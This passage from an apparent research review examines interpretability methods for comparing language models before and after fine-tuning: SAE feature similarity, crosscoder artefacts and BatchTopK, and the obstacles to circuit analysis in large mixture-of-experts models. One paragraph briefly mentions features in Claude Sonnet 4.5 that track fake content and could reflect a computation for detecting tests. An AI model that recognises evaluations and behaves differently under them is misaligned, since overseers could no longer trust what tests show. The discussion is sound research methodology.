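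A fixed dictionary can also make a small change look large. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, using 50 examples for tool calling and 2,000 for each of the others. The table compares the model's activity before and after training, and a value of 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction. "Raw" is the residual stream, and "features" is the activity of 262,000 SAE features.

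| Task | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, features | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (MultiNLI) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

After fine-tuning on logical inference, layer 22 looks almost unchanged by raw similarity but very different by feature similarity. The raw similarity of 0.960 can make the change look smaller than it is, since two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by about 28% of their length. The feature similarity can exaggerate the change, because a feature in this SAE switches on only above a threshold, and a slight change in the residual stream can turn it on or off.

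Chopra treats the drop in feature similarity as a real change in what the model represents, because the SAE stayed fixed. But the SAE describes the model less accurately after fine-tuning, and the experiment has no control that disturbs the model by the same amount without teaching it anything. Some of the features that changed were unrelated to the task. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't measure changes from a base model.

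### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids part of this problem by learning one dictionary for both models. It reads their activity on the same text and describes the two together:

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

Each feature has a single activity $f_j$ but a separate direction in each model. If only the chat model needs a feature, its direction in the base model should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

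$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

A value of 0.5 means that the feature is equally strong in both models, and a value close to 1 suggests that it exists only in the chat model. Minder and colleagues showed that many of these apparently chat-only features are artefacts of how the crosscoder learns. Earlier work had interpreted such features as concepts that fine-tuning introduced. The crosscoder's training penalises the length of every direction to keep the description simple, and this penalty can produce artefacts in two ways.

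Complete shrinkage can occur when a concept is present in the base model but weaker than in the chat model. The crosscoder sets the concept's base direction to zero because doing so reduces the training penalty more than it increases the error. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one feature in the chat model and different features in the base model. The researchers found pairs of supposedly chat-only and base-only features that pointed in the same direction.

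To detect both errors, they measured how well each chat-only feature could account for activity in the base model. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, a standard crosscoder had found 3,176 chat-only features, but most were not specific to the chat model. The researchers then trained another crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features in each batch of text instead of penalising length. Most of its chat-only features passed the same test, including features for refusing requests, for noticing false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own experiences.

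The researchers also tested whether these features affect behaviour by adding groups of them to the base model's activity and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, while the other half closed 6%. Restoring the chat model's activity only at the tokens that mark user and assistant turns worked about as well as adding the more chat-specific half. This fits the cue-following experiments of Gupta and colleagues, where much of what post-training seemed to add depended on chat format.

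BatchTopK is a clear improvement, but it doesn't settle whether fine-tuning creates new features. As Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text. Suppose a direction for suspicion is active in the base model only on detective stories, and fine-tuning makes it active on users' questions. On those questions, only the chat model uses the direction, so the crosscoder could list it as chat-only even though the base model already had it. An SAE trained before fine-tuning tends to produce the opposite error, making new features look old.

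Minder and colleagues say that conclusive evidence for the amplification claim "remains elusive" and that much of the earlier work used toy models or studied narrow changes, such as those in one circuit. Their own experiments avoid some of those limits but cover only small models and middle layers.

### From features to circuits

None of these studies or system cards traces a circuit in a frontier model both before and after post-training. Gupta and colleagues tested circuits only in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and their null result at 70 billion was based only on the model's behaviour.

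Comparing features can't replace that test, because a feature is only an intermediate result. The features for fake content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have become more active because the same attention heads responded to more clues, because other heads began to contribute, or because a new computation began to detect tests in another way. All three would produce the same increase. Steering doesn't distinguish them either, since it shows what a feature affects, not what activates it. Wang and colleagues suggest circuit analysis as a next step, as does Anthropic.

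Circuit analysis would be much harder in current models than in GPT-2 small. The larger *DeepSeek-V4* model has 61 layers, each with 128 attention heads and 385 experts, which are separate MLP blocks. That makes more than 31,000 components, compared with 1,188 in Qwen3-4B. Each token passes through only seven of the experts in a layer, so the clean and corrupted prompts in a patching experiment may not use the same ones. Training can also change which experts process a given input, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2*. An expert could then become part of a circuit simply because the model began sending tokens to it.

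Some developers also change a model's design during post-training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes two such changes: storing keys and values less precisely, and limiting which earlier positions some later layers can search. In the paper's example, those layers search a pool of 16,384 positions. A short prompt would fit entirely within that pool, so the limit would affect only long inputs, which the circuit studies have mostly avoided. On long inputs, comparing the base and final models would mix the effects of training with those of the new design.
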